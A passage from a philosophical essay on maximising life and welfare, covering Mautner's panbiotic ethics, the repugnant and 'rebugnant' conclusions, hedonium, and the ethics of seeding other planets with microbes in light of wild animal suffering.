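|---|---|---|
| 1,000 watts | People living as in an industrial society | 3 × 10⁴⁷ kg-years |
| 200 watts | Active bacteria | 1.4 × 10⁴⁸ kg-years |
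| 100 watts | Mautner's working assumption | 3 × 10⁴⁸ kg-years |
| 2 watts | A human body, counting only its own metabolism | 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ kg-years |
| 0.001 watts | An almost dormant organism | 3 × 10⁵³ kg-years |

The comparison is rough, because the 2-watt figure leaves out the energy lost in capturing sunlight and growing food. Active bacteria still score badly, because each kilogram of them burns far more energy than a kilogram of human being. The measure therefore favours organisms that use energy slowly, rather than microbes as such. Industrial comforts reduce the score to a tenth of what Mautner's working assumption allows. Thinking also takes a lot of energy, since a human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts, roughly seven times the body's average power per kilogram. An organism that thinks will usually score lower per unit of energy than one of the same mass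 that doesn't.

Mautner remarks that a single bacterium living for ever would have an infinite BIOTA. No real bacterium could live for ever, because living takes energy. But by this formula, an immortal bacterium would score the same as an immortal civilisation, since both totals are infinite.

Mautner partly answers the problem of dormant organisms. He writes in the book that inert organisms "are not alive", and in 2014 he counts only active biomass. This excludes frozen spores, but life has no obvious minimum speed. A cell that repairs one protein a year and divides once in ten thousand years still carries out the gene-and-protein cycle. If Mautner set a minimum level of activity, organisms just above it would score highest.

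In the Solar System, nutrients run short before energy does, so the amount of living mass depends on how efficiently organisms use scarce elements. Mammals need nearly twice as much nitrogen per kilogram as average living matter. The asteroids could therefore yield 6 × 10²⁰ kilograms of mixed life but only 3 × 10²⁰ kilograms of human beings, so the mixed life scores twice as high on Mautner's measure.

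That comparison may be less clear than it looks, because the hydrogen and potassium columns in the 2005 paper's table of yields appear to be swapped. If the yields are recalculated from the listed concentrations, potassium runs out before nitrogen for mixed life, which falls to about 3.3 × 10²⁰ kilograms, hardly more than the human figure. Bacteria fall to about 10²⁰ kilograms. Flowering plants, which need little potassium or nitrogen, come to about 8 × 10²⁰. On these numbers, the nutrients would support a greater mass of mammals than of bacteria, but a far greater mass of plants than of either. If people can use only the nutrients that dissolve in water, nitrogen is again the limit and mixed life keeps its advantage of about two to one.

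A given score is also compatible with very different numbers of people. In the 2009 paper, Mautner supposes that 100,000 kilograms of other life support each human being, so the 6 × 10²⁰ kilograms would support 6 × 10¹⁵ people, but the same mass with no people in it would have the same BIOTA.

### Consciousness, quality and the robots

In the 2009 paper, Mautner says that the quality of future life matters, that human beings may wish to maximise conscious life, and that biological brains should stay in control. He doesn't want a universe of sluggish plants. A fair assessment of his view has to include these wishes and ask whether someone who accepted only the principle of maximising life would have any reason to share them.

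Mautner seems to treat the wish for consciousness as an addition to his basic objective of continuing DNA-and-protein life. He introduces it as something we may want "from a subjective point of view as conscious humans". In 2014 he writes more explicitly that microbial ecosystems can fulfil the basic objective, and that people may also want evolution to lead to conscious intelligence. He accepts in the same paper that counting biomass "does not account for the quality of life".

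Mautner does link enjoyment to survival in places, suggesting that creatures who enjoy being alive will be keener to carry on, which makes enjoyment useful. The book treats pleasure similarly: the people who survive and propagate best are those who take pleasure in health, safety and having children, so healthy pleasures serve life and are good. Happy delusions, by contrast, can "lead smiling to death". On this reasoning, happiness that did nothing for survival would add nothing to the value of the future, and an organism that propagated just as reliably without happiness would be no worse.

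Mautner suggests in the book that people may want to turn as much of the living mass as possible into conscious beings. This goal can conflict with maximising BIOTA. In the Solar System, if the nitrogen figures are right, turning everything into human beings would halve the total. Someone with both goals must decide how many kilogram-years of plants to give up for one kilogram-year of conscious life, and Mautner doesn't say how to weigh them. If a conscious kilogram counts a million times as much as an unconscious one, nearly all the value comes from consciousness rather than from life as such. If it counts only slightly more, a large enough mass of plants or microbes will be worth more than the conscious beings.

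Control by biological brains more plausibly follows from the principle. Mautner argues that such brains have a vested interest in continuing their own form of life, while robots might come to compete with it. This prediction could be wrong, since humans have already built weapons that could kill most people. If robots turned out to look after the biosphere more reliably than people do, panbiotic ethics would seem to recommend putting them in charge.

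Even if Mautner is right about this, the principle supports only as many minds as are needed to spread and maintain life. Minds are useful while there are planets to settle and asteroids to turn into soil. Once life has reached everything within range, a small maintenance crew might be enough, and any further minds would use energy that could keep slower organisms alive.

Mautner's ban on replacing people with robots follows from what he counts as life, not from doubt that machines could have minds. In the book he expects robots to develop desires, "the love of existence and the fear of death", but he excludes them from the family of life even if they are self-aware and more intelligent than we are. Their BIOTA would be zero. This keeps his ideal future from turning into Bostrom's society of unconscious machines, but it also gives no weight to machines that have desires and fear death.

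Mautner's own method makes his exclusion of robots harder to defend. He argues that a bacterium has a purpose by considering how it behaves and ignoring its internal workings. A robot that sought its own survival and built copies of itself would pass the same test, yet he excludes it because of its internal composition, silicon. He could reply that chemical composition is also observable, so the robot and the bacterium are not equivalent. But if differences of that kind count, so do the differences between a bacterium and a deliberate planner, and the bacterium would then no longer qualify as having a purpose.

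Mautner also does not hold to the chemical rule for ever. He writes in the book that "conscious organized matter of any kind may qualify as living beings" at a time when ordinary atoms may have decayed, and he imagines descendants made of electromagnetic fields. Since he thinks that human judgement decides what counts as life, he is entitled to stretch the definition when the alternative is that life ends. But these descendants would have no genes or proteins, and would share only consciousness and a line of descent with us. This raises the question of why those would be enough in the distant future when, by his rule, being conscious does not help a robot qualify as alive today.

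### A danger to all life as an infinite risk

In the 2009 paper, Mautner refuses to accept even a small danger to all life, and this rule overrides everything else. He reasons that such a danger is an infinite risk, which no finite cause can justify.

His own estimates don't support the word "infinite". The largest is 3 × 10⁵⁹ kilogram-years, and in 2014 he calls the potential amounts of life "immense, but finite". A small chance of losing a finite amount is a finite expected loss, which a large enough gain can outweigh. Suppose a project has a one-in-a-billion chance of ending all life and otherwise raises the universe's total by 1%. The expected loss is 3 × 10⁵⁰ kilogram-years, and the expected gain is about 3 × 10⁵⁷, ten million times as much. Mautner recommends both the goal of maximising BIOTA, which in expectation favours going ahead, and the rule about infinite risk, which forbids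 it.

Mautner might reply that the future could be infinite. He stresses that cosmologists have observed only a small fraction of cosmic time, and he hopes that our descendants will find a way to extend life without end. But a 1% chance of an infinite future has the same expected value as a 99% chance, because both expected values are infinite. Anyone who reasoned this way would have no grounds for preferring the safer plan, even though the rule is meant to make us prefer it.

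Taken literally, the rule also forbids too much. Almost anything a technological society does carries some tiny chance of ending all life, and so does doing nothing, because the Earth will not stay habitable for ever. The rule would reject both plans in the earlier example, Garden and Outposts. It would also count against Mautner's own programme, because he wants people to redesign organisms and settle space, and he warns in the book that any society able to expand in space will also be able to destroy itself.

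A more workable version would require us always to choose whatever makes the extinction of life least likely, and to consider other things only to break ties. This rule can at least guide us when every option is dangerous. But exact ties between probabilities are rare, so the amount of life, as measured by BIOTA, would hardly ever affect a decision. The rule would also require us to let a billion people die if that lowered the chance of life's extinction by one in a trillion.

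Very few disasters would kill everything. Bacteria living deep underground, for example, would probably survive a nuclear war that killed every human being. Mautner nonetheless argues that human extinction "would be total extinction", because only human beings can carry life beyond the death of the Sun. On this view, people matter greatly because they can rescue other life. The argument depends on a guess that no other species on Earth will develop spaceflight in the long time that remains. If one did, human extinction would be a rather small loss by Mautner's measure.

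Most of what Mautner wants from the rule does not depend on anything being infinite. In the book he applies it mainly to total war, and says that no passing cause, even the pursuit of justice, can justify the danger. A person can agree because the loss would be enormous and irreversible. Welfarists can give the same reason, though they would measure the loss by the people who died and the good lives that never followed, rather than in kilogram-years as Mautner would.

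## The bacteria objection and the universe of barely conscious beings

Mautner excludes the self-aware robot because it has no genes or proteins. *Maximizing life universally*, a post by a member of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, proposes a definition of life that would include it. The post objects to pleasure and pain as moral standards because drugs can easily manipulate both, and because judging by them can lead to killing sick people against their will. Life and death seem to the member a more interesting basis for ethics, provided that physics and information theory can define life.

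The post offers two rough versions of the goal, which is to maximise either the amount of computation that energy causes before it degrades into heat or the number of orderly events. The author claims no skill in physics and suspects the details are "severely wrong", but lists some rules that might serve the goal: kill as little as possible, have lots of children, farm sustainably, collect solar energy in deserts, build computers, settle space and, ultimately, create a superintelligence, even if that ends humanity.

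Most of these rules would suit someone with ordinary values. While people have little power, producing more order and helping people live well require much the same things, such as food and electricity. Only the last rule shows how much the two aims differ. The author seems uneasy too, since the same post mentions other ideals with more personal appeal, such as protecting humanity and holding back dangerous AI.

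Other members were unimpressed. One recommended preference utilitarianism, which judges outcomes by how far people get what they want, because it avoids the author's complaints about pleasure and still concerns something people care about. This critic found the author's values as alien as those of a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Another asked whether it would matter if life filled the universe but no living thing could do more than exist. The author answered that the aim was not really to maximise the number of lives, but to use free energy so as to maximise the use of energy, and "not for anything else". That answer makes the worry worse, because nobody has to benefit from the energy use.

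The author's two complaints about pleasure also count against the proposal. Drugs supply pleasure too easily, without the friendships and achievements that usually bring it, but computation and order are also easy to produce. And a utilitarian who kills a patient against his will may at least be trying to spare him pain, whereas the proposal would permit the end of everybody in exchange for more computation.

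### The cheapest thing that qualifies

The prediction that a life-maximiser would fill the universe with bacteria is one case of a general argument. Suppose someone wants as much as possible of some quantity and has a fixed amount of energy, E. If each unit needs energy e, they can produce E/e units, so they look for the method with the lowest e and use it everywhere. Music, memory and conversation take energy, so they disappear unless they count towards the quantity or reduce the energy each unit needs. The argument assumes that the same energy could go to any of these uses and that every unit counts equally.

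If the quantity to be maximised is the number of organisms, smaller organisms have the advantage. A typical bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram, so one person's weight in bacteria outnumbers humanity by millions to one. Mautner's BIOTA avoids this problem by counting mass. If the quantity is computation, a machine that does nothing except repeatedly add one to a number will score higher than a machine that proves theorems. If it is orderly events, quartz crystals could score well, because the crystal in an ordinary watch vibrates very regularly, 32,768 times a second, on very little power.

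The definition could require complex order, or computation that solves hard problems. Each extra condition raises the minimum standard, but the maximiser then makes vast numbers of things that only just meet it, such as the fractal-shaped bacteria that one participant in the discussion suggested. To be safe, a definition would have to include everything that matters, in the right proportions.

A biocentrist may not mind a galaxy of bacteria. The argument is a problem for people who say they want life, order or computation but are picturing cities, forests and clever machines.

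### Counting only those who feel something

An obvious fix is to count only conscious beings, which excludes the bacteria, the counters and the quartz. But people disagree about what a being needs in order to count. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, reports that many philosophers think sentience gives a being moral status. Some think consciousness may be enough without good or bad feelings, and others think preferences may be enough without any experience.

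If consciousness alone is enough for a being to count, the one that takes the fewest resources to create may be a creature with only the contentless static that Ginsburg and Jablonka imagined. If preferences are enough, it may be an unconscious machine with one preference that is very easy to satisfy, so the critic who recommended preference utilitarianism has a version of the same problem.

Sentience looks more promising, especially if we weight each being by how well its life goes. That weighting leads back to the total view and its repugnant conclusion about lives barely worth living.

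Sebo (2023), in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, illustrates the reasoning with numbers. Population A has a million people with a million units of pleasure each, and population B has two million people with 999,999 units each. Many people would choose B, because everyone is nearly as happy and there is almost twice as much pleasure. The next population has four million people with 999,998 units each, the next has eight million with 999,997, and so on until everyone has a single unit. The last step, from two units to one, adds no pleasure, but by then the total is far greater than in A.

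The size of this last population would be a number with about 301,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. But on the total view, a far smaller population would be better than Population A. Population A contains a trillion units of pleasure, so a trillion and one people with one unit each would be enough.

Derek Parfit, the philosopher who named the repugnant conclusion, compared it to milk. The greatest mass of milk might be in a huge heap of bottles that hold one drop each. Parfit (2004), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, imagines a crowd of people who never suffer but have only "muzak and potatoes". He likens them to the utility monster, which Robert Nozick invented as an objection to utilitarianism. The monster gains more happiness from any resources than everyone else loses by giving them up, so utilitarians should apparently give it everything.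 Parfit thought nobody could imagine a life as good as the monster's would have to be, but we can easily imagine the muzak crowd, and utilitarianism would require the same sacrifice for them.

### Welfare per watt

The repugnant conclusion compares populations regardless of the resources they need. Anyone planning to fill a galaxy has a limited supply of energy and must consider how much welfare each use of it would produce. Suppose there are only two kinds of mind. The numbers are invented, except for the human brain's 20 watts.

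| | Large mind | Small mind |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare per year | 100 | 1 |
| Power needed | 20 watts | 0.1 watts |
| Yearly welfare per watt | 5 | 10 |
| Minds that one megawatt supports | 50,000 | 10 million |
| Total welfare per year | 5 million | 10 million |

The total view favours the small minds because together they have twice the welfare of the large minds, although each has only a hundredth as much as a large mind. If a small mind needed 0.4 watts instead, a megawatt would support 2.5 million of them, and the large minds would have twice the total welfare. The total view would also favour the large minds if engineers could raise the welfare of each from 100 to 300 without using more power.

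In general, if the available power is P and each mind has welfare w and needs power p, total welfare is P × w/p. For a given P, this total depends only on the ratio w/p, and not separately on how many minds there are or how well each one lives.

The best size of mind therefore depends on how welfare grows with power. If doubling the power more than doubles the welfare, the optimum is a few enormous minds, or one. If doubling the power always less than doubles the welfare, the optimum is the smallest mind that can feel anything. The best size could also lie in between. Suppose that a mind needs 0.05 watts to be conscious, and that its welfare grows with the square root of any power beyond that. Welfare per watt is then highest at 0.1 watts, twice the minimum.

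Nobody knows which of these is closest to the truth. So the total view, on its own, could favour intensely happy giants as easily as a universe of barely conscious beings. Sebo expects that the best population will probably consist of beings much smaller or much larger than us, because there is no particular reason why humans should be the ideal size. He adds that a human population would look like the muzak crowd to a few giants, and like a utility monster to a swarm of ants.

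### Happy insects, microbes and matter arranged for pleasure

In Ned Beauman's novel *Venomous Lumpsucker*, a character redesigns a species of gnat to produce welfare. The adult insect, called a "yayfly", has no mouth, cannot avoid predators, and spends its few hours of life in overwhelming joy. The insects are clones and breed by the billion on kelp.

In *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel works out how they compare with people. He assumes that the resources needed to sustain one person for a day could produce a hundred million yayflies, which would weigh about as much as a heavy adult. He gives yayflies only a 0.1% chance of being sentient. If they are, each gets a millionth of the pleasure in a human life. Over a human lifetime, which he rounds up to 100,000 days, the expected pleasure is

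0.001 × 100,000,000 × 100,000 × 0.000001 = 10,000

where 1 is the pleasure in one human life. (Schwitzgebel gives the result as a thousand, but his own figures multiply to ten thousand.) Someone who maximised expected pleasure would choose the insects, even while thinking that they almost certainly feel nothing. Schwitzgebel suggests that readers who find this wrong should consider whether classical utilitarianism is mistaken.

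A reader of his post replied that rejecting utilitarianism may not be enough to avoid this result, because it also seems to follow for anyone who thinks that pleasure is good for those who have it, that promoting welfare is important, and that more welfare is better.

Sebo, who coined the name "rebugnant conclusion", reaches a different verdict. He argues that utilitarians should accept in theory that a large population of ants could be better than a small population of human beings, but that they have reasons not to act on this in practice. Many small animals produce huge numbers of young, most of which soon die, so their lives may contain more pain than pleasure, and we know little about how to improve them. Human beings may also need to survive for a long time to help insects on a large scale. But these reasons depend on the circumstances and could cease to apply as we learn more. For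 instance, a warmer climate may favour smaller animals, and if their lives were good on balance, their gains could outweigh human losses. Sebo thinks climate change might still be bad overall, because it threatens the people who could one day spread welfare beyond the Earth.

Requiring sentience was supposed to exclude bacteria, but Sebo thinks it would be rash to say there is no chance that microbes feel anything. Earth has roughly 10³⁰ bacteria. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of their being sentient is one in a billion, and that each would then have a billionth of a human's welfare. Their total expected welfare would equal that of a trillion people, more than a hundred times the human population. Sebo calls this problem "Pascal's bugging", after a puzzle in which a mugger extracts money by promising ever larger rewards at ever smaller odds.

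Sebo's own candidates are nematodes, tiny worms with about 300 neurons each. He cites an informal estimate that the Earth has between 10²³ and 10²⁴ neurons, mostly in small land arthropods, fish and nematodes. Humans, with about 86 billion neurons each, would have less than 1% of the total. Sebo doubts that welfare is a simple function of neuron count, so we can't use the estimate to work out how much nematodes matter. But there are so many of them that even a very small weight for each one could add up to a large total.

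One response is to ignore possibilities below some tiny probability. That would stop microbes from dominating every decision, but the cutoff is hard to justify. It also wouldn't exclude yayflies for someone who thinks insects have a one-in-ten chance of sentience.

If computers can be conscious, a planner doesn't need insects or microbes. Mogensen notes the idea that digital minds could contribute enormously to the future, for good or ill, partly because copying them would be cheap and reliable. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), Carl Shulman takes this to its limit. He calls matter arranged for efficient computing "computronium". Computronium that produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy is "hedonium", and its counterpart for pain is "dolorium". If a civilisation made either in quantity, a hedonistic utilitarian could ignore nearly everything else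 in the galaxy, including all the people and animals living on its planets. The value of the future would be roughly

(energy spent on hedonium × H) − (energy spent on dolorium × D)

where H and D are the pleasure and the pain that each unit of energy yields.

Shulman's default assumption is that H and D are equal. A designer would not have to copy the imbalance found in animals, where pain may seem more powerful than pleasure because a fatal injury loses an animal far more offspring than a single mating brings. If he is right, a civilisation only needs to make somewhat more hedonium than dolorium for the total to be good. One commenter objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so painful states of mind may be easier to produce. Shulman answered that this link between pain and damage also comes from evolution. Knutsson points out that the comparison leaves out the resources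 needed to make the hardware and software. Even if pain and pleasure took equal energy to run, pain might take fewer resources to build.

For a hedonist, a galaxy of hedonium is the best outcome physics allows, so the argument that maximising favours whatever takes the fewest resources is no objection to it. Other people may feel about hedonium as the LessWrong author felt about drugs, but if they think value can be added up, their own values probably have an equivalent. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Hedonium* mentions a broader term, "utilitronium", which can cover whatever state someone considers ultimately valuable, such as the satisfaction of preferences.

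### What it costs to avoid the conclusion

Some philosophers would raise the standard that a life must meet before it makes the world better. On a critical-level view, the value a life adds is its welfare minus a fixed amount, called the critical level. If the level is 10, each large mind in the table counts as 90 and each small one as −9. A universe of small minds then has negative value, even though each of them has a life worth living. A planner would next look for the minds above the critical level that need the fewest resources. John Broome supposes that lives at that level would be reasonably good, so these minds would at least have better lives than the small ones.

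A problem arises when we compare these lives with very bad ones. Suppose one outcome contains a million people in misery, with welfare of −50 each, and another contains a hundred million people with fairly good lives at 9, just below the critical level of 10. The miserable people count as −60 each, or −60 million in total, while the others count as −1 each, or −100 million. So the view implies that the outcome with the fairly good lives is worse. This is often called the sadistic conclusion, and Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, could not see how a view that implied it could be true. A milder version gives lives between zero and the critical level neither positive nor negative value. This implies that it would be no worse for people to have lives barely worth living than lives just short of reasonably good, which Parfit thought callous.

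Parfit preferred to say that some goods are better than any amount of others. The muzak population has no art or science, no deep love or friendship, and no achievements such as bringing up children well. On his later view, each drab life adds value, and that value doesn't diminish as their number grows, but no number of drab lives could be better than a large enough number of excellent ones. He reasoned similarly that no number of the earliest sentient animals, with slight pleasures like those of lizards basking in the sun, would be better than many people living the best human lives.

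A long series of creatures, each only slightly different from the last, connects those animals to us, so it is hard to see where the change could come. Parfit answered that many comparisons of value are imprecise. Being a fairly successful writer might be no worse for you than being a doctor, and being a doctor might be no worse than being a slightly more successful writer. Yet being the less successful writer is clearly worse than being the more successful one. So a series of steps can end somewhere worse even if no single step is for the worse. Each step from human beings down to lizards could be like this.

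But Parfit also had to answer an argument that starts with a group of people at welfare level 100. In a second world, the same number of people are at 101, and there are a million times as many others at 95. That seems better. In a third world, everyone from the second is at 99. A very small minority has lost two points and everyone else has gained four, so total welfare is higher and more equally distributed. If that is better still, we can repeat the two moves until everyone's life is barely worth living. Parfit therefore had to deny that the third world is better than the second. He admitted that this denial is not plausible in itself, and defended it only as less implausible than the repugnant conclusion.

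Parfit's view would not stop a planner from looking for the kind of life that needs the fewest resources to contain art and friendship, and that life might not be human. It is also unclear what his view implies about yayflies. He found the repugnant conclusion much less repugnant if the beings in the crowd lived for "one ecstatic hour", because some of the best things in life would still exist. But ecstasy is the only thing on his list that a yayfly has.

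Another option is to value variety. Parfit discusses views on which extra good lives at the same level of welfare add less and less value, so that their total never exceeds a limit, just as a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on never exceeds one. If we apply this to lives of the same kind, the billionth cloned yayfly adds almost nothing, and a planner would add more value by creating something new. But the planner will look for the differences that are easiest to produce and still count, and might make a trillion kinds of gnat. We would have to say which differences matter, and our answer would probably be close to Parfit's list of the best things in life.

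Suffering causes more trouble for these views. The billionth person's agony is surely as bad as the first's, so Parfit thought the badness of each person's suffering cannot diminish as more people suffer, and he saw no plausible way to treat happiness differently. If we did treat it differently, by limiting the total value of good lives but not the total badness of terrible ones, a large enough civilisation with one terrible life in a billion would be worse than nothing, however happy everyone else was.

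The remaining choice is to accept the repugnant conclusion. Sebo does, and argues that self-interest and bias towards our own species would lead us to reject it even if it were true. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, note that formal arguments have shown that avoiding it requires giving up something else. People who accept it keep a simple theory in which every good life makes the world better. But they must also agree that enough basking lizards would be better than humanity at its best, and perhaps that humanity should make way for them. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong observe that some readers will find this demotion of humanity absurd enough to justify rejecting any principles that require it.

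In a 2021 joint statement in *Utilitas*, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, 29 researchers, including Zuber, Venkatesh, Sebo and Broome, agree that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. They do not endorse the conclusion or the total view, and they leave open whether avoiding the conclusion counts in a theory's favour. They also disagree about their reasons. Some think our intuitions fail with such large numbers, or that we unconsciously picture ourselves in the crowd, or that we mistake lives barely worth living for bad ones. Parfit rejected the explanation about large numbers. He wrote that we may be unable to picture a trillion people, but we understand perfectly well the belief that no number of them would be enough.

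The statement also argues that the vast population may never be a realistic option, so theories that disagree about it could still give the same advice in practice. This is more reassuring for a government planning for one planet than for someone allocating the energy of a galaxy, who would have to choose among enormous populations. On the total view, that choice would depend on whether a watt produces more welfare in small minds or large ones.

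## Seeding other planets with microbes

Within this century, people may be able to send bacteria to lifeless planets around other stars so that life can start there. Advocates call this directed panspermia. Mautner and the physicist Gregory Matloff proposed it in the 1970s, and Mautner's motive is panbiotic ethics. The people who launched the microbes would die long before the project had any results, so it makes little sense unless life elsewhere is valuable for its own sake.

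### Probes, comets and targets

Soryl and Sandberg (2025), in *To seed or not to seed*, think one kilogram of cargo would be enough, according to Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar travel. The container would hold freeze-dried bacterial spores in sheaths that block ultraviolet light and dissolve in water. When dried and frozen, the bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans* can survive a dose equal to hundreds of millions of years of Earth's background radiation. A kilogram of bacteria contains roughly a million billion cells, so a mission could succeed even if nearly all of them died on the way.

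Microbes could be delivered quickly or slowly. *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia* (Sivula, 2022) describes using a bank of lasers to push a probe's thin sail to high speed, and a magnetic or electric sail to slow the probe on arrival. Christopher McKay, Paul Davies and Simon Worden prefer to inject microbes into comets that are leaving the Solar System, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Ethics of Directed Panspermia* (2022). A metre of ice cuts the radiation dose by a factor of about 100,000. When such a comet passed through another planetary system, it would shed dust grains large enough to hold many microbes but small enough to enter an atmosphere without heating up much. At the speed of Borisov, a comet that came from another star, the trip to Alpha Centauri would take about 40,000 years. Travelling a distance equal to the galaxy's radius would take 500 million years, which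 is probably too long, since the three scientists expect known organisms to survive for tens to hundreds of millions of years inside a comet.

Estimates of how soon this could happen vary. Sivula wrote in 2022 that the first interstellar flight might take place within a generation. But the probes engineers have in mind would carry about a gram, not a kilogram, and nobody has yet built the lasers to propel them or slowed a craft down at another star. Centauri Dreams puts the comet method within a century or two. In his essay for the Institute for Futures Studies, Sandberg expects seeding to become affordable very soon, even for small nations and wealthy individuals.

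Most proposals target young planetary systems, where native life has had little time to begin. *Space ethics to test directed panspermia* (2014) adds that a probe aimed at a whole star-forming cloud would not need precise navigation, and that microbes might then spread naturally between the new planets. Epsilon Eridani, a nearby star less than a billion years old, is a possible target if it has a suitable planet. The physicist Claudius Gros, founder of the seeding proposal Project Genesis, suggests planets that orbit small red stars and have had oxygen in their atmospheres from the beginning. The oxygen would have stopped life from starting there, but life brought from elsewhere might thrive.

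### How the verdict depends on values and on how common life is

Sivula begins with the best case he can make for seeding. The Earth can support life for another 1 to 3.5 billion years, while some red dwarf stars will shine for trillions. Life is valuable in itself, or at least it is better for life to exist than not. It may be rare in our galaxy, and humanity, the only species that could carry it elsewhere, might not last long. He concludes that we have a prima facie duty to spread life to other planetary systems.

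Two of these premises could easily be false, so Sivula works out what would follow if they were. He considers three views about what has intrinsic value and three possibilities about the galaxy. The table summarises his verdicts on seeding.

| What has intrinsic value | Life is rare | Only simple life is common | Complex life is common too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only human beings | Weak case | Weak case | Weak case |
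| Only complex life, such as sentient animals | Strong case | Strong case | Weak case |
| All living things | Very strong case | Depends on the aim | Depends on the aim |

Someone who values only human beings has little reason to seed planets that no human can reach, and may think the money would do more good protecting humanity. This could change if people came to find purpose in the project. Someone who values only complex life wants the microbes as ancestors of that life, so it doesn't matter to them if the galaxy is already full of bacteria. If it is already full of animals, they have no strong reason to add more, unless they think life descended from Earth's has special importance.

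Biocentrists would disagree about the bottom row. If it only matters that life exists somewhere, there is no need to add ours to a galaxy that already has plenty. If more life is always better, as Mautner believes, seeding is worthwhile however much there is. A biocentrist who cares about variety might welcome the new species that would evolve, but Earth's microbes might also prevent the planet from producing a completely different kind of life that would have added more variety.

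Sivula also considers someone who is unsure whether additional life makes the universe better. Each addition might improve it equally, improve it by less than the one before, or make no difference. Seeding does good on the first two views and only wastes resources on the third. Someone who takes all three seriously therefore has reason to seed other planets, given that no one could reasonably think it bad to create life when other things are equal.

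But other things may not be equal, since none of the three views counts how the new creatures' lives would go for them, which is all that matters to a welfarist. Whether life is common elsewhere hardly matters on that view, except where the newcomers would harm it. A planet of unfeeling bacteria is worth no more than a barren one, but a planet of animals with mostly bad lives is worse than either. A welfarist therefore has reason to hope that the new life stays too simple to matter, which is what critics feared in the cases discussed so far.

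### Why natural selection might produce mostly bad lives

The philosopher Gary O'Brien argues in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation* (2021) that a successful mission would probably make the universe worse. He thinks most wild animals on Earth experience more suffering than enjoyment, and that natural selection explains why. If so, we should expect the same wherever sentient animals evolve.

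One cause is the large number of young that many animals produce, which also worried Sebo. Sivula mentions that a trout lays 200 to 6,000 eggs a season and a bullfrog 6,000 to 20,000. If the population stays the same size, on average only two of a pair's offspring survive to replace them, and the rest die young. Some die as eggs, before they can feel anything, but many hatch and starve or get eaten.

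Scarcity is another cause of suffering. Animals multiply until food or space runs short, so hunger returns even after a good year. The third is antagonism, as predators and parasites evolve to take energy from other animals. Natural selection doesn't make early death painless, because an animal that dies before it breeds leaves no descendants whether it suffers or not.

*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, an unpublished manuscript, adds that evolution may select for suffering directly. Pain teaches animals to avoid injury and predators, and the manuscript cites evidence that punishment generally guides behaviour more effectively than reward.

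In a later paper, O'Brien (2024) estimates how much suffering seeding a planet could cause. He assumes that ten trillion wild animals die each year and that each has suffered, on balance, for one minute. That is about 19 million years of suffering every year (O'Brien gives 18.2 million). If a seeded planet had animals for a billion years, the total would be about 19 quadrillion years. Lowering the chance of seeding that planet by 0.1% would therefore prevent, in expectation, about 19 trillion years of suffering. On O'Brien's figures, this is more than a thousand times what all the animals we exploit for food suffer in a year.

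O'Brien also has an argument that doesn't depend on totals. He thinks that anyone who creates sentient beings has duties to them, as parents have to their children, including a duty to give them "a reasonable chance of flourishing". Parents who conceived a thousand children, knowing that 998 would starve in infancy, could not excuse themselves by pointing out how happy the other two were. People who seed a planet would be in a worse position, because they could not feed, protect or even find out about the animals that came from their microbes. The writer Brian Tomasik had made a similar comparison with religion. Theologians ask why a good God would create so much cruelty in nature, and he thinks future humans should ask themselves the same question before they create new ecosystems.

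The comparison with parents may not hold, because billions of years of evolution would separate the launch from the first animal, and the senders would not choose any animal's body or circumstances. Some people will think this makes the senders too remote to count as creators. But the senders could foresee the results of the process they started, and many of them would launch the microbes because they hoped that animals would evolve. It is hard for them to take credit for the animals while denying responsibility for how those animals live.

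### Are wild lives really bad on balance?

O'Brien's estimate assumes that the average wild life contains more suffering than pleasure. Suppose that out of a thousand young fish, 999 die after one minute of net suffering and one grows up. The total would be zero if the survivor had about 17 hours more pleasure than suffering, at the same intensity. If being eaten is a hundred times as intense as the pleasures of a fish, the survivor would need about ten weeks, which a fish that lives for several years might manage. But O'Brien deliberately chose one minute as an underestimate. If the young fish took a day to starve, and starving were as intense as being eaten, the survivor would need more than 270 years.

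These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on unknown facts, such as when a young fish becomes sentient, how long it usually takes to die and how bad dying is compared with the pleasure of feeding. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* reports that Gregory Mikkelson, and Heather Browning and Walter Veit, have given some support to the view that nature contains more pleasure than suffering. The manuscript finds their arguments weak and says they justify uncertainty at most. It adds that people who agree on the facts can still disagree about the total, because some think no amount of pleasure makes up for an animal burning alive in a wildfire.

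Under O'Brien's argument about duties, positive total welfare would not be enough, because even if one fish in a thousand has a wonderful life, the other 999 never had a reasonable chance of one.

Some people object that O'Brien's view would oblige us to exterminate Earth's wild animals. The manuscript answers that we can condemn people for planning to conceive and abandon a child, yet not want to kill orphans. Existing animals usually try to stay alive, and killing them would wrong them in a way that never creating them would not. This answer works for someone who believes that killing is wrong in itself. A strict welfarist who thinks wild lives are bad has to rely on practical reasons not to kill them, such as our ignorance and the harm that mass killing would do to our values.

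Centauri Dreams is sceptical for a simpler reason: all life involves suffering, yet we choose to live. That choice is good evidence that most human lives are worth living, but it is little evidence about the life of a young fish that starves soon after hatching and has never compared living with not living.

A biocentrist can also accept everything O'Brien says about suffering and still favour seeding, if the existence of life is valuable enough to outweigh the suffering. Sivula notes that this won't persuade anyone already worried about suffering. For the reply to work, a biocentrist would have to say how much suffering a living planet can contain before a dead one would be better.

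### The chance of later civilisations

One of the animal species might eventually found a civilisation. Its members might live very good lives for a very long time, and they might learn to relieve the suffering around them. O'Brien (2024) thinks humanity's survival could be good for wild animals because humans might learn to help them, and no other species on Earth is likely to.

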